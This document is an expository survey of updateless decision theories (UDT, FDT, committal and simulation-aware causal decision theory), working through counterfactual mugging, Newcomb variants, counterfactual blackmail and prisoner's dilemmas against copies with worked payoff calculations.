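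Paying the driver doesn't commit an agent to paying the mugger. The decision theorist Abram Demski distinguishes two kinds of updateless reasoning in *Two Types of Updatelessness*. In "all-upside" cases, the agent does better in the same situation in which it makes the choice. In "mixed-upside" cases, the benefit goes to other possible versions of the agent, which it no longer believes to be actual.

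Demski's example of a gain-only case is Agent Simulates Predictor, a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent has enough computing power to work out what the Predictor forecast. If the agent uses the result, it will treat the forecast as settled and take both boxes. The Predictor can foresee this and leaves the opaque box empty. An agent that one-boxes without using the result gets the million. The case has no coin toss that could make this policy turn out badly.

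A commenter on Demski's post distinguishes the cases by what the agent's choice rules out. In Agent Simulates Predictor, choosing differently can mean that the agent's present situation never arises, whereas in the mugging the agent will have lost the toss whatever it chooses. By this standard, the transparent version and Parfit's hitchhiker are also gain-only cases if their predictors are perfect. Such a driver always gives the agent a lift if its policy is to pay her, and always leaves it behind if its policy is to refuse.

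With a 99% accurate driver, a policy of paying becomes a gamble, because she may misjudge the agent and leave a payer in the desert or give a refuser a free lift. But an agent that has reached the city under a policy of paying has won this gamble, whereas Nesov's agent has lost the one it faced.

In the mugging, the value of the policy also depends on the probability that the agent originally gave to heads. If this was h, committing to pay was worthwhile only if

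$10,000h > $100(1 − h),

which means that h had to be greater than 1/101, or about 1%. An agent that thought heads was less likely than this would have had no reason to commit. Demski accordingly describes the claim that a mixed policy has a higher expected value as subjective, because it depends entirely on the agent's prior beliefs. In a gain-only case, the agent doesn't have to weigh one branch against another.

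An agent might take an intermediate position and give the branch that didn't happen some weight, but less than the actual one. If it counts a dollar there as worth w dollars here, it will pay Nesov's Predictor when $10,000w is greater than $100, so any weight above 1% is enough. If the prize were $101 instead of $10,000, a fully updateless agent would still pay, because the policy was worth 50 cents before the toss, but the intermediate agent would need a weight above 99%. It could therefore accept Nesov's terms and refuse the worse ones, although it would have to explain where its weight came from.

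*Two Types of Updatelessness* notes that a decision theory can secure the gains in gain-only cases without recommending the mixed gambles. A commenter replies that such a theory wouldn't last, because an agent that expects a mugging tomorrow and can rewrite itself today so that it will pay maximizes its ordinary expected utility by doing so. The reply is convincing for agents that can prepare for future muggings, but it doesn't give an agent a reason to pay if it has already lost the toss and never rewrote itself.

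Even before the toss, a general policy of paying muggers might not be best. A commenter on Nesov's post invented No-mega, a being that gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Nesov's Predictor. Suppose an agent will meet No-mega with probability q and otherwise meet Nesov's Predictor. A policy of paying the Predictor is better only if

$4,950(1 − q) > $10,000q,

so q has to be less than about 33%.

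Dismissing No-mega because the agent has in fact met the Predictor relies on something the agent has learned since the earlier standpoint. If the agent may use that fact, the objector will ask why it may not also use the fact that the coin landed tails. A defender of paying has to justify using the first fact while setting aside the second.

Repeating the game makes the cost of ignoring the coin's result more obvious. In *A Defense of Open-Minded Updatelessness*, Demski imagines that the Predictor returns a week later and asks for more money based on the *same* coin toss. If the agent still judges its policy by the original 50% chance of heads, the offer looks as good as it did the first time, so it pays again. After a year of weekly visits on Nesov's terms, it would have paid $5,200 for winnings it knew from the first visit it would never receive.

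### The counterfactual prisoner's dilemma

Two contributors to LessWrong independently devised a variant in which paying benefits the agent in the world that actually happens. A perfect Predictor tosses a coin, tells the agent the result, and asks for $100 whichever way it lands. It then gives the agent $10,000 if it predicts that the agent would have paid had the coin landed the *other* way. The agent has four possible policies:

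| Policy | Net payoff on heads | Net payoff on tails |
|---|---|---|
| Always pay | $9,900 | $9,900 |
| Pay on heads only | −$100 | $10,000 |
| Pay on tails only | $10,000 | −$100 |
| Never pay | $0 | $0 |

The counterfactual prisoner's dilemma gets its name because it has the structure of a Prisoner's Dilemma between the agent and the version of it that would have seen the coin land the other way. Suppose the coin has landed heads. The $10,000 depends on what the agent would have done on tails, so refusing to pay now saves $100 whether or not the agent receives the $10,000. The same reasoning applies on tails. An agent that always follows this reasoning gets nothing, while one that always pays nets $9,900 however the coin lands.

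The case is a problem for the view that an agent should consider only courses of events compatible with what it knows. An agent that has seen heads and ignores what it would have done on tails ignores something that determines whether it gets $10,000. Those who put the case forward conclude that we should judge policies instead of individual acts.

Critics reply that an agent can have a good reason to pay without caring about unrealised worlds. The agent would probably reason the same way on heads and on tails, so paying on heads is strong evidence that it would also have paid on tails. Similarly, two people who think alike might face an ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma in separate rooms, one with green walls and one with blue. The colour of the walls is unlikely to affect what either person decides, and how the coin landed may have just as little effect on the agent's decision.

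Let c be the probability that the EDT agent's responses to heads and tails match. After seeing heads, the agent values paying at $10,000c − $100 and refusing at $10,000(1 − c), so it should pay if c is greater than 0.505. The benefit is money in the actual world, so this agent can consistently refuse Nesov's Predictor, which offers nothing on tails. CDT still recommends refusing, because paying on heads doesn't *cause* the agent to have been disposed to pay on tails.

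Defenders of the original argument respond by making the demands unequal. Suppose the Predictor asks for $100 on heads but $200 on tails. An agent that always pays still does well, netting $9,900 on heads and $9,800 on tails. But the two choices now differ, and an agent that would pay $100 wouldn't automatically pay $200. The defenders conclude that the agent must consider its whole policy.

The response fails because these amounts are too close together. The evidential argument doesn't require the agent's two choices to match with certainty. With a $10,000 prize, the agent should pay $200 on tails if c, the probability that the choices match, is greater than 0.51, and almost any agent that reasons consistently will meet that condition.

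Suppose instead that the demand on tails is $9,000. An agent that always pays still comes out ahead on both outcomes, by $9,900 on heads and $1,000 on tails. But to pay on tails for evidential reasons, the agent must be more than 95% confident that its responses to heads and tails match. If it is only 90% confident, it will refuse on tails. It can work this out when it sees heads, so it has no reason to pay there either, and it gets nothing on either outcome. Correlation therefore explains why some agents should pay in the symmetrical version, but it doesn't secure the gain in every version.

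Judging whole policies isn't enough either if the agent still takes the coin's result into account. In the original version, an agent that has seen heads finds that the best policy *given heads* is to pay only on tails, which yields $10,000, and one that has seen tails likewise finds it best to pay only on heads. Either way, the agent refuses to pay now, so the Predictor gives it nothing. To get the $9,900, it has to choose its policy without regard to how the coin landed, as MacDermott and colleagues' two changes would require.

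The counterfactual prisoner's dilemma thus gives an agent a reason to set aside what it has observed, because doing so leaves it better off on both heads and tails. But an agent could limit this practice to policies that leave it better off however the coin lands. It would then pay $100 in the counterfactual prisoner's dilemma and refuse to pay Nesov's Predictor, since a policy of paying the Predictor leaves it $100 worse off on tails.

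## How do updateless theories use commitments never made?

To collect $9,900 in the counterfactual prisoner's dilemma, an agent has to choose its policy as if it hadn't seen the coin. Updateless theories make this a general rule. The agent works out what it would have been best to commit to before it observed anything, and does it, even if it never made the commitment and never had the chance to.

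### The procedure

An updateless agent goes through four steps:

1. It lists the policies it could follow, each of which covers every observation it might make.
2. It scores each policy by its expected utility according to an earlier state of belief.
3. It picks the policy with the highest score.
4. It performs the act that this policy assigns to what it has actually observed.

Write π for a policy, w for a possible course of events, and P₀ for the earlier probabilities. The score of a policy is

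V(π) = Σ P₀(w : π) × U(w),

where the sum runs over all courses of events, and P₀(w : π) is the earlier probability of w on the supposition that the agent follows π. If π* is the policy with the highest score and the agent observes o, it performs π*(o). The observation determines which part of the policy the agent carries out, but has no influence on which policy it picks. The supposition can be evidential or causal, which makes a difference when an agent plays against a copy of itself.

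In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, the agent sees either a full box or an empty one and has two possible responses to each, so there are four policies. The Predictor fills the box if it expects the agent to leave the thousand on seeing the million. If it is 99% accurate about this, the scores are:

| Policy | Chance of a full box | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-box only if the box is full | 0.99 | 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 | $990,010 |
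| Always one-box | 0.99 | 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 | $990,000 |
| Always two-box | 0.01 | 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 | $11,000 |
| Two-box only if the box is full | 0.01 | 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $0 | $10,010 |

An updateless agent leaves the thousand if it sees the million and takes the thousand if it sees an empty box. CDT and EDT agents would have paid up to $979,010 to bind themselves to this plan, but an updateless agent follows it without being bound. Nearly all of the gain comes from how the agent responds to a full box, because the Predictor forecasts only that response.

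The right response to an empty box depends on what the Predictor rewards. Under the looser rule that Meacham uses, the Predictor leaves the box empty for an agent that would one-box only on seeing the million, so the policy at the top of the table is worth only about $1,000 and always one-boxing is best. If the Predictor makes a mistake about an agent that always one-boxes, the agent will see an empty box, take only that box, and get nothing. Critics have devised harsher cases of this kind, including one in which the agent can see a bomb in the box.

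The earlier calculations also cover the other cases. In the standard problem, the agent can't see into the opaque box before choosing, so a policy is just an act, and the agent one-boxes. In counterfactual mugging, a policy of paying has an expected value $4,950 higher than a policy of refusing, so the agent pays the $100 when the coin lands tails.

### When updating makes no difference

An updateless agent can still respond to evidence, because its policy may assign different acts to different observations. Wei Dai, a contributor to LessWrong, gives an example in the post that introduced updateless decision theory, *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009). An urn contains five red balls and five white ones. As someone draws them one by one, an AI states the probability that the next ball will be red, and more accurate probabilities earn a higher score. The best policy is to state the proportion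 of the remaining balls that are red. If the first ball is red, the AI gives a probability of 4/9 that the second will be too, just as it would if it updated its beliefs.

The two methods agree here because the AI's prediction after a red ball affects its score only if the first ball is red, and has no effect on the chance of drawing one. When every observation is like this, the score of a policy splits into separate parts:

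V(π) = Σ P₀(o) × E[U | o, π(o)].

The agent can then find the best act for each observation separately. Multiplying by P₀(o) doesn't change which act is best, so the best policy has the agent do whatever it would have done after updating.

The score doesn't split up like this in the cases where the theories disagree. In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, the agent's response to a full box affects the probability of seeing one. In counterfactual mugging, its response to tails affects what it receives on heads. An agent that considers only what it has observed ignores these effects.

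CDT and EDT agents would agree in advance to pay the mugger but would refuse when asked for the money. *Updateless Decision Theory*, an online reference entry, calls this dynamic inconsistency. An updateless agent avoids it by judging its policies by the same beliefs before and after the coin toss.

### Why no earlier act is needed

A contract to one-box helps an agent by making the Predictor expect it to one-box. The Predictor can expect the same of an agent that has signed nothing, if it can foresee how the agent will reason. MacDermott and colleagues imagine an agent that arrives at the transparent boxes without having committed to anything. It realises it would have liked to commit to leaving the thousand, and decides to leave it anyway. There is a 99% chance that the Predictor foresaw this decision and filled the box.

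The explanation works only if the Predictor can foresee the agent's reasoning. Suppose that a CDT agent becomes updateless after the forecast because of a chance remark that the Predictor could not have anticipated. The agent will probably find the opaque box empty. Even if the box happens to be full, the agent gives up $1,000 and gains nothing by changing its mind.

David Gauthier discussed choosing between policies in *Assure and Threaten* (1994). *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein 2014) credits him with advocating decisions based on global policies. Meacham groups him with McClennen, whose resolute chooser carries out a plan it has already adopted, and contrasts both with his own proposal, which doesn't require the agent to have committed itself earlier.

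Meacham calls his proposal *committal decision theory*. It evaluates *comprehensive strategies*, which assign an act to every decision problem an agent might face. A decision problem here includes the agent's beliefs and desires at the time, as well as the acts available to it. The *committal expected utility* of a strategy s is

CoEU(s) = Σ ic(w : s) × iu(w),

where ic stands for the agent's initial credences, or degrees of belief, and iu for its initial utilities. The agent should perform the act picked out by a strategy with the highest committal expected utility. What it has learned still matters, because the strategy can prescribe different acts for agents with different beliefs. Meacham mentions several ways of understanding "initial", which can lead to different choices.

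He uses this theory to argue against excusing standard decision theory when an agent loses out because it cannot bind itself. He accepts that it would be unfair to blame a theory for a loss that no theory could prevent without binding. But in Satan's Apple, an Eve who follows committal decision theory can take the first hundred pieces and stop without binding herself. Since taking more pieces is always slightly better, she has to settle for a strategy that is good enough. She also has to choose the same strategy at each offer, or she might keep raising the number and end up taking every piece.

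One might ask why an agent should do what seems reasonable according to its initial beliefs instead of its current ones. Meacham replies that this begs the question if "reasonable" means whatever standard decision theory recommends. If it means whatever committal decision theory recommends, an agent that follows the theory is already doing what is reasonable according to its current beliefs. This reply shows that the objector needs a further argument, but it doesn't give a reason to adopt committal decision theory. For that, Meacham relies on the theory's more intuitive verdicts in cases like Eve's.

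*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* offers a different reason to follow the earlier policy, which is that doing so is something like cooperating with one's past self. On this view, the reason comes from outside decision theory, which may appeal to people who find updateless theories absurd. But if the agent never held the earlier beliefs, it is unclear which past self it would be cooperating with.

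Committal decision theory also has the awkward consequence that Meacham's alcoholic should go to the bar and not drink, even though she expects to give in once she is there. The theory evaluates this strategy as if she will follow it, but she has no binding device to keep her from drinking.

Meacham also gives a variant, marked with a star, that uses the agent's current utilities and its current opinion about what its initial credences were:

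CoEU*(s) = Σᵢ cr(icᵢ) × Σ icᵢ(w : s) × u(w).

Here cr(icᵢ) is the agent's present confidence that its initial credences were icᵢ, and u is its present utility function. Suppose an agent facing the mugger has forgotten its initial credence in heads. It is 80% confident that this credence was 0.5 and 20% confident that it was 0. Paying is worth 0.8 × $4,950 + 0.2 × (−$100) = $3,940, so the agent pays. Seeing tails would affect this calculation only if it changed the agent's opinion about what it originally believed.

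The choice of utilities matters when an agent's values change. Meacham imagines an agent that at first values only the happiness of sentient beings and later values only money. Under the original formula, the agent would keep promoting happiness after it had stopped caring about happiness, whereas under the starred formula it would pursue money.

### Wei Dai's theory

Dai asks the reader to imagine being the decision algorithm of an AI. The algorithm, S, receives an input X, which contains all its memories and sensory data, and must return an output. S chooses by working out what would follow from returning one output on X rather than another. The choice affects any program that runs S on X, and any program that runs a different algorithm whose output always matches that of S. Dai treats the physical universe as a program that runs S, so the AI can choose its output based on how it wants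 that program to run.

He represents counterfactual mugging as a short program in which the AI starts with $100, and the Predictor asks for payment on heads instead of tails. On heads the program runs S to see whether the AI pays, and on tails the Predictor works out what S would have returned on heads. If the Predictor is always right, an AI that pays ends up with nothing on heads and $10,100 on tails, for an average of $5,050. An AI that refuses has $100 either way, so paying is better by $4,950 on average, the same difference as before.

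This calculation doesn't require the AI to lower the probability of tails after it sees heads. The AI can safely ignore a possible world only if that world would run the same way whatever the AI returned.

McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, sets out two versions of the theory formally. Let E be a complete history of how all the relevant programs run, and let M be the probability of that history if the algorithm behaves in a certain way. On receiving X, the algorithm does one of the following:

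- **UDT1:** return the output Y with the highest value of Σ M(X, Y, E) × U(E).
- **UDT1.1:** find the mapping f from inputs to outputs with the highest value of Σ M(f, E) × U(E), then return f(X).

In a comment on *UDT1.01*, a post about the theory's development, Dai explains that he had often described UDT1 as optimising the whole mapping. But he had specified it as choosing the best output for the input received, and assumed that this would produce the best mapping.

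Suppose someone copies an agent, shows one copy the number 1 and the other the number 2, and asks each to press button A or button B. Both win a prize if they press different buttons. Under UDT1, the copy that sees 1 tries to choose the best button for that input, but the best button depends on what the other copy presses. The problem looks the same to both, so they may well press the same button. Under UDT1.1, each copy compares all four mappings from numbers to buttons and finds that "A on 1, B on 2" and "B on 1, A on 2" both win. If the copies break the tie in the same way, they choose the same mapping, press different buttons, and win. An earlier commitment to that mapping would have coordinated them in the same way, but neither copy needs to have made one.

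### Counterfactual blackmail

Soares and Fallenstein call the choice of a mapping from observations to acts *policy selection*. They illustrate it with an artificial agent that has grown rich on the stock market. An honest researcher obtains the agent's source code and can predict perfectly how it will respond to threats. The researcher has a computer virus that would crash the market, costing the agent and the researcher at least $150 million each. Once deployed, the virus does nothing for a day, during which the agent can prevent the crash by paying $100 million. The researcher is very averse to risk and deploys the virus only if the agent will almost certainly pay.

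Once the virus is out, paying costs the agent $100 million and refusing costs it at least $150 million. A CDT agent therefore pays. The researcher can foresee this, so the agent becomes a target. An agent that selects policies compares the following instead:

| Policy on seeing the virus | What the researcher does | Agent's result |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | Deploys the virus | −$100 million |
| Refuse | Leaves the agent alone | $0 |

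The agent adopts the policy of refusing and never receives the threat. A CDT agent would also choose this policy if it could commit before the researcher obtained its code.

If the researcher can make mistakes, an agent with a policy of refusing may have to refuse after the virus is deployed and suffer the crash. Suppose the researcher is 99% accurate about whether the agent would pay, deploys the virus whenever it expects payment, and the crash would cost $150 million. An agent that pays then loses $99 million on average, while one that refuses loses $1.5 million. Refusing is the better policy whenever the researcher is more than 60% accurate. But if the researcher wrongly targets an agent that refuses, the agent loses $50 million more than it would have by paying.

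Soares and Fallenstein argue that agents that select policies outperform agents that condition on their observations whenever the two methods disagree. An agent that selects policies can always choose to act as it would after updating, so it uses another policy only if that policy scores higher. This is correct if we measure performance by expected value before the observation. The agent can still do worse after some observations, as it does when it pays the mugger on tails.

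Evidential agents are vulnerable to a different threat. In another of Soares and Fallenstein's cases, there is a 0.4% chance that a scandal has struck a company in which the agent has invested, which would cost the agent $150 million. A researcher who knows whether there is a scandal writes to the agent asking for $100 million if and only if either there is no scandal and the agent would pay, or there is a scandal and the agent would refuse. The message explains this rule. An EDT agent that receives it pays, because paying would be proof that there is no scandal.

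The agent's policy doesn't affect whether there is a scandal. If its policy is to pay, it gives up $100 million 99.6% of the time and loses $150 million to the scandal the rest of the time, so it loses an average of $100.2 million. If its policy is to refuse, it loses only the average cost of the scandal, $0.6 million. An EDT agent that judged policies before receiving the message would therefore refuse. A CDT agent refuses even after receiving it, because paying can't undo a scandal.

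### Playing against a copy

So far, an agent has been able to avoid its losses by choosing a policy without updating on what it has seen. Soares and Fallenstein show that this isn't always enough. In their version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, two identical deterministic agents each choose to cooperate or defect, without communicating:

| | Copy cooperates | Copy defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 2 for each | 0 for the agent, 3 for the copy |
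| Agent defects | 3 for the agent, 0 for the copy | 1 for each |

Let p be the agent's probability that its copy cooperates. Under CDT, p stays the same whatever the agent does, so cooperating is worth 2p and defecting is worth 2p + 1. The agent defects, its copy does too, and each gets 1.

In a prisoner's dilemma between an agent and its copy, giving up updating makes no difference, because neither observes anything that could affect its choice. The only policies are cooperating and defecting, which are also the only acts. The right choice depends on whether the agent should hold its copy's act fixed while it considers changing its own.

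MacDermott and colleagues distinguish two meanings of "changing the agent's decision rule". They consider two agents that run the same source code, which a machine compiles separately for each. A *physical* change alters the compiled code for only one agent. A *logical* change alters how the code compiles wherever it occurs, so both agents change together. An agent that reasons about logical changes cooperates, because it considers only two outcomes: both cooperate and get 2, or both defect and get 1.

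Soares and Fallenstein think cooperating also seems prudent when the other player is an imperfect copy who makes the same choice as the agent 90% of the time and the opposite choice 10% of the time. With their payoffs, cooperating is worth 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 and defecting is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2. A causal theorist would again object that the agent's choice doesn't influence the other player. Soares and Fallenstein accept that defecting would be right if someone could reprogram the agent after the copying, since the other player would then no longer have to match it.

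The same distinction matters in a blackmail case. Suppose the researcher has a copy of the agent's *original* code, and the agent can modify itself after the theft but before the researcher decides whether to deploy the virus. Physically changing the agent now would not affect the stolen code. Soares and Fallenstein conclude that even a CDT agent that selects policies would pay. If it expects the researcher to deploy the virus regardless, a modification that made it refuse would cost it another $50 million. They calculate that such an agent might pay $49 million to avoid being modified this way. An agent that reasons about logical changes recognises that the researcher's copy will make the same decision about the modification, so it accepts the modification and the researcher leaves it alone.

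### Functional decision theory

Functional decision theory (FDT) combines policy selection with reasoning about logical changes. Yudkowsky and Soares tell the agent to treat its decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and to ask, "Which output of this very function would yield the best outcome?" Levinstein and Soares (2020), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, base the theory on *subjunctive dependence*, the relation between systems that implement the same function. The Predictor in Newcomb's problem subjunctively depends on the agent's decision if it works out what the agent's decision function will output. *Cheating Death in Damascus* presents FDT as a generalisation of Dai's theory and a successor to Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory.

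As Yudkowsky and Soares formulate it, an FDT agent chooses its function's output for the observation it has actually made, much as in UDT1. MacDermott and colleagues warn against confusing this with updating, because the agent evaluates that one entry in its policy without assuming that the observation had to occur. For simplicity, they treat FDT as choosing the whole policy.

They then separate its two ingredients by considering theories that have only one of them, along with updateless versions of EDT and CDT:

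| Theory | Standard problem | Transparent version | Dilemma against a copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | Two-box | Two-box | Defect |
| EDT | One-box | Two-box | Cooperate |
| FDT with updating | One-box | Two-box | Cooperate |
| Updateless CDT | One-box | One-box | Defect |
| Updateless EDT | One-box | One-box | Cooperate |
| FDT | One-box | One-box | Cooperate |

In the transparent version, all three theories that condition on the full box recommend two-boxing, and all three that don't recommend one-boxing. Logical causation makes no difference there, since an updateless CDT agent one-boxes without it. In the dilemma against a copy, the agent defects under CDT whether or not it updates, and cooperates under FDT whether or not it updates. (The table assumes that the agent's decision rule has a physical influence on the forecast in Newcomb's problem, which it wouldn't have if the Predictor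 had worked from stolen code or from DNA at birth.)

Both versions of EDT also recommend cooperating, because the agent's choice is evidence about what its copy will do. MacDermott and colleagues think updateless EDT is probably an adequate substitute for FDT. It seems to differ from FDT only in cases that philosophers doubt are well defined, such as the one in which a gene causes both smoking and cancer. Yudkowsky and Soares regard that case as an advantage of FDT. An FDT agent smokes, because its decision function doesn't affect whether it carries the gene.

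### Working out the logical consequences

FDT requires an agent to know what would happen if its decision function gave a different output. MacDermott and colleagues point out that nobody can yet say how an agent could find this out, even in principle. An experimenter can assign decision rules to agents at random and record the results, but can't change the output of a mathematical function and see what happens. Dai assumed that the algorithm had a "mathematical intuition" that would supply the probabilities.

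Soares and Fallenstein describe one attempt to do better. The agent considers the possible outcomes from best to worst, searches for a mathematical proof that some policy leads to each one, and adopts the first such policy it finds. When the researcher has the agent's original code, the best outcome is losing nothing. The agent can prove that refusing to pay leads to this outcome, so it refuses. It cannot prove the same of paying, because the researcher would target an agent that pays.

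This method fails for an algorithm that does only one thing. Suppose an algorithm always outputs "Low", which is worth 1, although "Medium" would be worth 2 and "High" 3. We can prove that the algorithm never outputs "Medium". In standard logic, anything follows from a false assumption, so we can also prove that if the algorithm outputs "Medium", the result is worth 3. The search may therefore identify "Medium" as the best policy. An agent that applies the method to itself avoids this error, because a proof that it would never choose a policy could lead it to choose that policy, a contradiction. But Soares and Fallenstein regard the general problem as unsolved.

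Good predictions can even put such an agent at a disadvantage. Soares and Fallenstein describe a game in which a human and an agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers total 10 or less, each player receives the number of dollars they wrote down. Otherwise, neither gets anything. The human expects the agent to predict her choice, so she writes 9. The agent predicts this and writes 1. The human gets what a commitment to 9 would have given her without making one, because the agent predicts her choice and adapts to it.

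In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) avoided the problem of logical consequences by telling their agent how the forecast depended on its policy. Infra-Bayesianism is a framework for agents that can't assign a probability to every hypothesis and instead choose the policy with the best worst-case expected value. When such an agent rules out a course of events, it keeps a record of the value its policy would have had there. In the Newcomb test, the transparent box held $1 and the opaque box held $10 or nothing. The agent chose a probability of one-boxing, and a simulated Predictor based its forecast on that probability, with an accuracy between 50% and 100%. In results averaged over 1,000 episodes, the agent two-boxed when the accuracy was below 55% and one-boxed when it was above, which is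 the best policy for these payoffs. However, the agent already knew the payoffs and the Predictor's accuracy. It also chose before seeing anything that could have revealed the forecast, so the test couldn't show whether it would leave the $1 behind after seeing the $10.

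## Can causal reasoning reach the same choice without commitment?

Functional decision theory supports one-boxing, but it relies on logical consequences that nobody yet knows how to work out. Another defence of one-boxing relies only on ordinary causation. Suppose the Predictor makes its forecast by simulating the agent in so much detail that the simulated agent has the experience of facing two boxes. An agent with that experience then can't tell whether it is real or simulated. If it is simulated, the Predictor hasn't yet decided whether to fill the real box, and will fill it only if the simulated agent takes one box.

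Aaronson, in *Dude, it’s like you read my mind*, gave an early version of this argument in 2005. Cooper and colleagues do the sums for a CDT agent that thinks it is equally likely to be simulated or real. If it is simulated, one-boxing causes the million to be in the real agent's box. If it is real, one-boxing costs it the thousand. The advantage of one-boxing is therefore

0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500.

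The agent one-boxes under CDT without having committed itself to anything. It doesn't need to think that the two possibilities are equally likely. One-boxing is better whenever the agent's credence that it is simulated is greater than 1/1001, or about 0.1%. A CDT agent that didn't know whether the Predictor had already made its forecast had a similar reason to commit, since even a small chance of being in time was worth giving up $1,000.

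A commenter on *Simulation-aware causal decision theory*, a LessWrong post that defends the argument, objected that a theory is no longer CDT if it lets a choice affect an earlier forecast. No choice does so here, because the simulated agent chooses before the forecast is made and the real agent, who chooses afterward, doesn't affect it. Another commenter compared the agent to someone who knows that she is descended from a famous person, but not whether she is a grandchild or a great-grandchild. Such uncertainty is common and doesn't prevent causal reasoning. The argument also differs from functional decision theory, under which the agent's choice determines both the forecast and the final act, whereas here the agent influences only one of them.

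### What the simulated agent wants

The simulated agent will never spend the million, so if it cares only about what it receives itself, it gains nothing by causing the real agent's box to be filled. If such an agent thinks it is equally likely to be real or simulated, its expected payoff is $500 lower from one-boxing than from two-boxing, because one-boxing loses $1,000 if it is real and gains nothing if it is simulated.

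The argument therefore assumes that a simulated agent wants the real agent to have the money. *Simulation-aware causal decision theory* concedes that the argument may fail here, but suggests that anyone designing an agent to maximise utility would want it to behave this way. Cooper and colleagues build the assumption into their model by giving every instance of the agent the same utility function, which depends only on how the whole episode ends.

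In Newcomb's problem, a weaker assumption would be enough. Suppose an agent thinks it is equally likely to be simulated or real and, if simulated, would value a dollar for the real agent at w dollars for itself. It should one-box whenever w is greater than 0.001. Still, the argument works if an agent that "wants only money" wants a particular bank account to be full, but fails if it wants money for whoever is now choosing.

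### A predictor that is right 75% of the time

An agent's credence that it is being simulated depends on how often the Predictor runs simulations. In Cooper and colleagues' example, the Predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it runs no simulation and fills the box with probability 1/2. On tails, it simulates the agent and fills the box if and only if the simulated agent takes one box. A one-boxer therefore finds the million 75% of the time and a two-boxer 25% of the time.

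The agent exists once if the coin landed heads and twice if it landed tails. The Sleeping Beauty problem has the same structure. Researchers put Beauty to sleep and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her once. If it lands tails, they wake her twice and erase her memory of the first waking before the second. When she wakes, how confident should she be that the coin landed heads?

*Halfers* answer 1/2, because she knew she would wake however the coin landed and so has learned nothing about it. *Thirders* answer 1/3, because if the experiment were repeated many times, a third of her wakings would follow heads. Neal (2006), in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, finds the arguments for 1/3 conclusive, including one based on how she should bet.

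In the Newcomb case, a halfer gives tails a credence of 1/2 and divides it equally between the simulated agent and the real one, so its credence in being simulated is 1/4. A thirder gives equal credence to being the real agent after heads, the real agent after tails, and the simulated agent after tails, so its credence in being simulated is 1/3. The advantage of one-boxing under CDT is then:

- Halfing: 1/4 × $1,000,000 − 3/4 × $1,000 = $249,250.
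- Thirding: 1/3 × $1,000,000 − 2/3 × $1,000 ≈ $332,667.

Both favour one-boxing, but they can disagree when the stakes are closer. Suppose the transparent box holds $400,000:

| | Credence in being simulated | Advantage of one-boxing with $1,000 in the transparent box | Advantage with $400,000 in the transparent box |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT with halfing | 1/4 | $249,250 | −$50,000 |
| CDT with thirding | 1/3 | $332,667 | $66,667 |
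| Comparing policies in advance | – | $499,000 | $100,000 |

With thirding, the advantage is always two-thirds of what the agent would calculate by comparing policies in advance, so the two methods agree about which act is better. The agent chooses 1.5 times on average, once as the real agent and 0.5 times as the simulated one. A change of policy changes all these choices, and thirding divides their total effect by 1.5. Halfing gives too little weight to the simulated agent for this to work.

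Halfing also makes the answer depend on how the Predictor achieves its accuracy. Suppose the Predictor always simulates the agent but, a quarter of the time, does the opposite of what the result calls for. It is still right 75% of the time, but halfers and thirders now agree that the agent making the choice has a 1/2 probability of being the simulated one. With $400,000 in the transparent box, one-boxing adds $500,000 to the real agent's expected payoff if that agent is simulated and loses $400,000 if that agent is real, for an expected gain of $50,000. Halfers therefore one-box against this Predictor but two-box against the one that tosses a coin, while thirders one-box against both.

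### More than one permitted policy

The economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein had already proved in 1997 that when an agent is linked to its surroundings only through exact copies of itself, the *ex ante* best policy is always among those that CDT permits when combined with thirding. CDT permits a policy in this sense if the policy is *ratifiable*, meaning that an agent that expects to follow it finds no act with a higher causal expected utility than the acts it prescribes. A problem can have several ratifiable policies, and some of them may be bad.

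Suppose the Predictor runs two simulations as a precaution and fills the box only if both simulated agents take one box. This Predictor is never wrong about an agent that doesn't randomise. A thirder's credence in being simulated is 2/3. If the agent expects to one-box, it assumes the other simulated agent will too, so if it is simulated, its own choice determines whether the box is filled. One-boxing is then better by 2/3 × $1,000,000 − 1/3 × $1,000, or about $666,333. If the agent expects to two-box, it assumes the other simulated agent will too, which would keep the box empty whatever the agent itself does. One-boxing then has no benefit and a one-in-three chance of costing $1,000.

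So CDT permits both policies, and an agent that expects to two-box has no causal reason to one-box instead. CDT even permits the worst policy, one-boxing with probability 1/2000, because an agent that expects to do this is indifferent between the two acts. Binding itself to one-boxing before the prediction would guarantee the agent the million, whereas the simulation argument only makes one-boxing one of the policies it can settle on.

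### Which predictors can be modelled by simulations?

Cooper and colleagues ask how far this approach extends. Let p be the probability that the agent one-boxes, and F(p) the probability that the Predictor fills the box. For the 75% accurate Predictor, F(p) is 0.25 + 0.5p, and for the one that runs two simulations, F(p) is p². They prove that a fixed number of simulations can reproduce F exactly if and only if the probabilities of filling the box and of leaving it empty can both be written as polynomials in p and 1 − p with no negative coefficients. Each term then corresponds to a pattern of simulation results.

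Not every polynomial can be implemented by simulation. Suppose F(p) is 4p(1 − p), so that the Predictor always fills the box for an agent that tosses a fair coin and never does for one that always two-boxes. If the Predictor relied on simulations, it would have to leave the box empty whenever all the simulated agents two-boxed. But simulations of the coin-tossing agent will sometimes all two-box by chance, so the Predictor would sometimes leave that agent's box empty.

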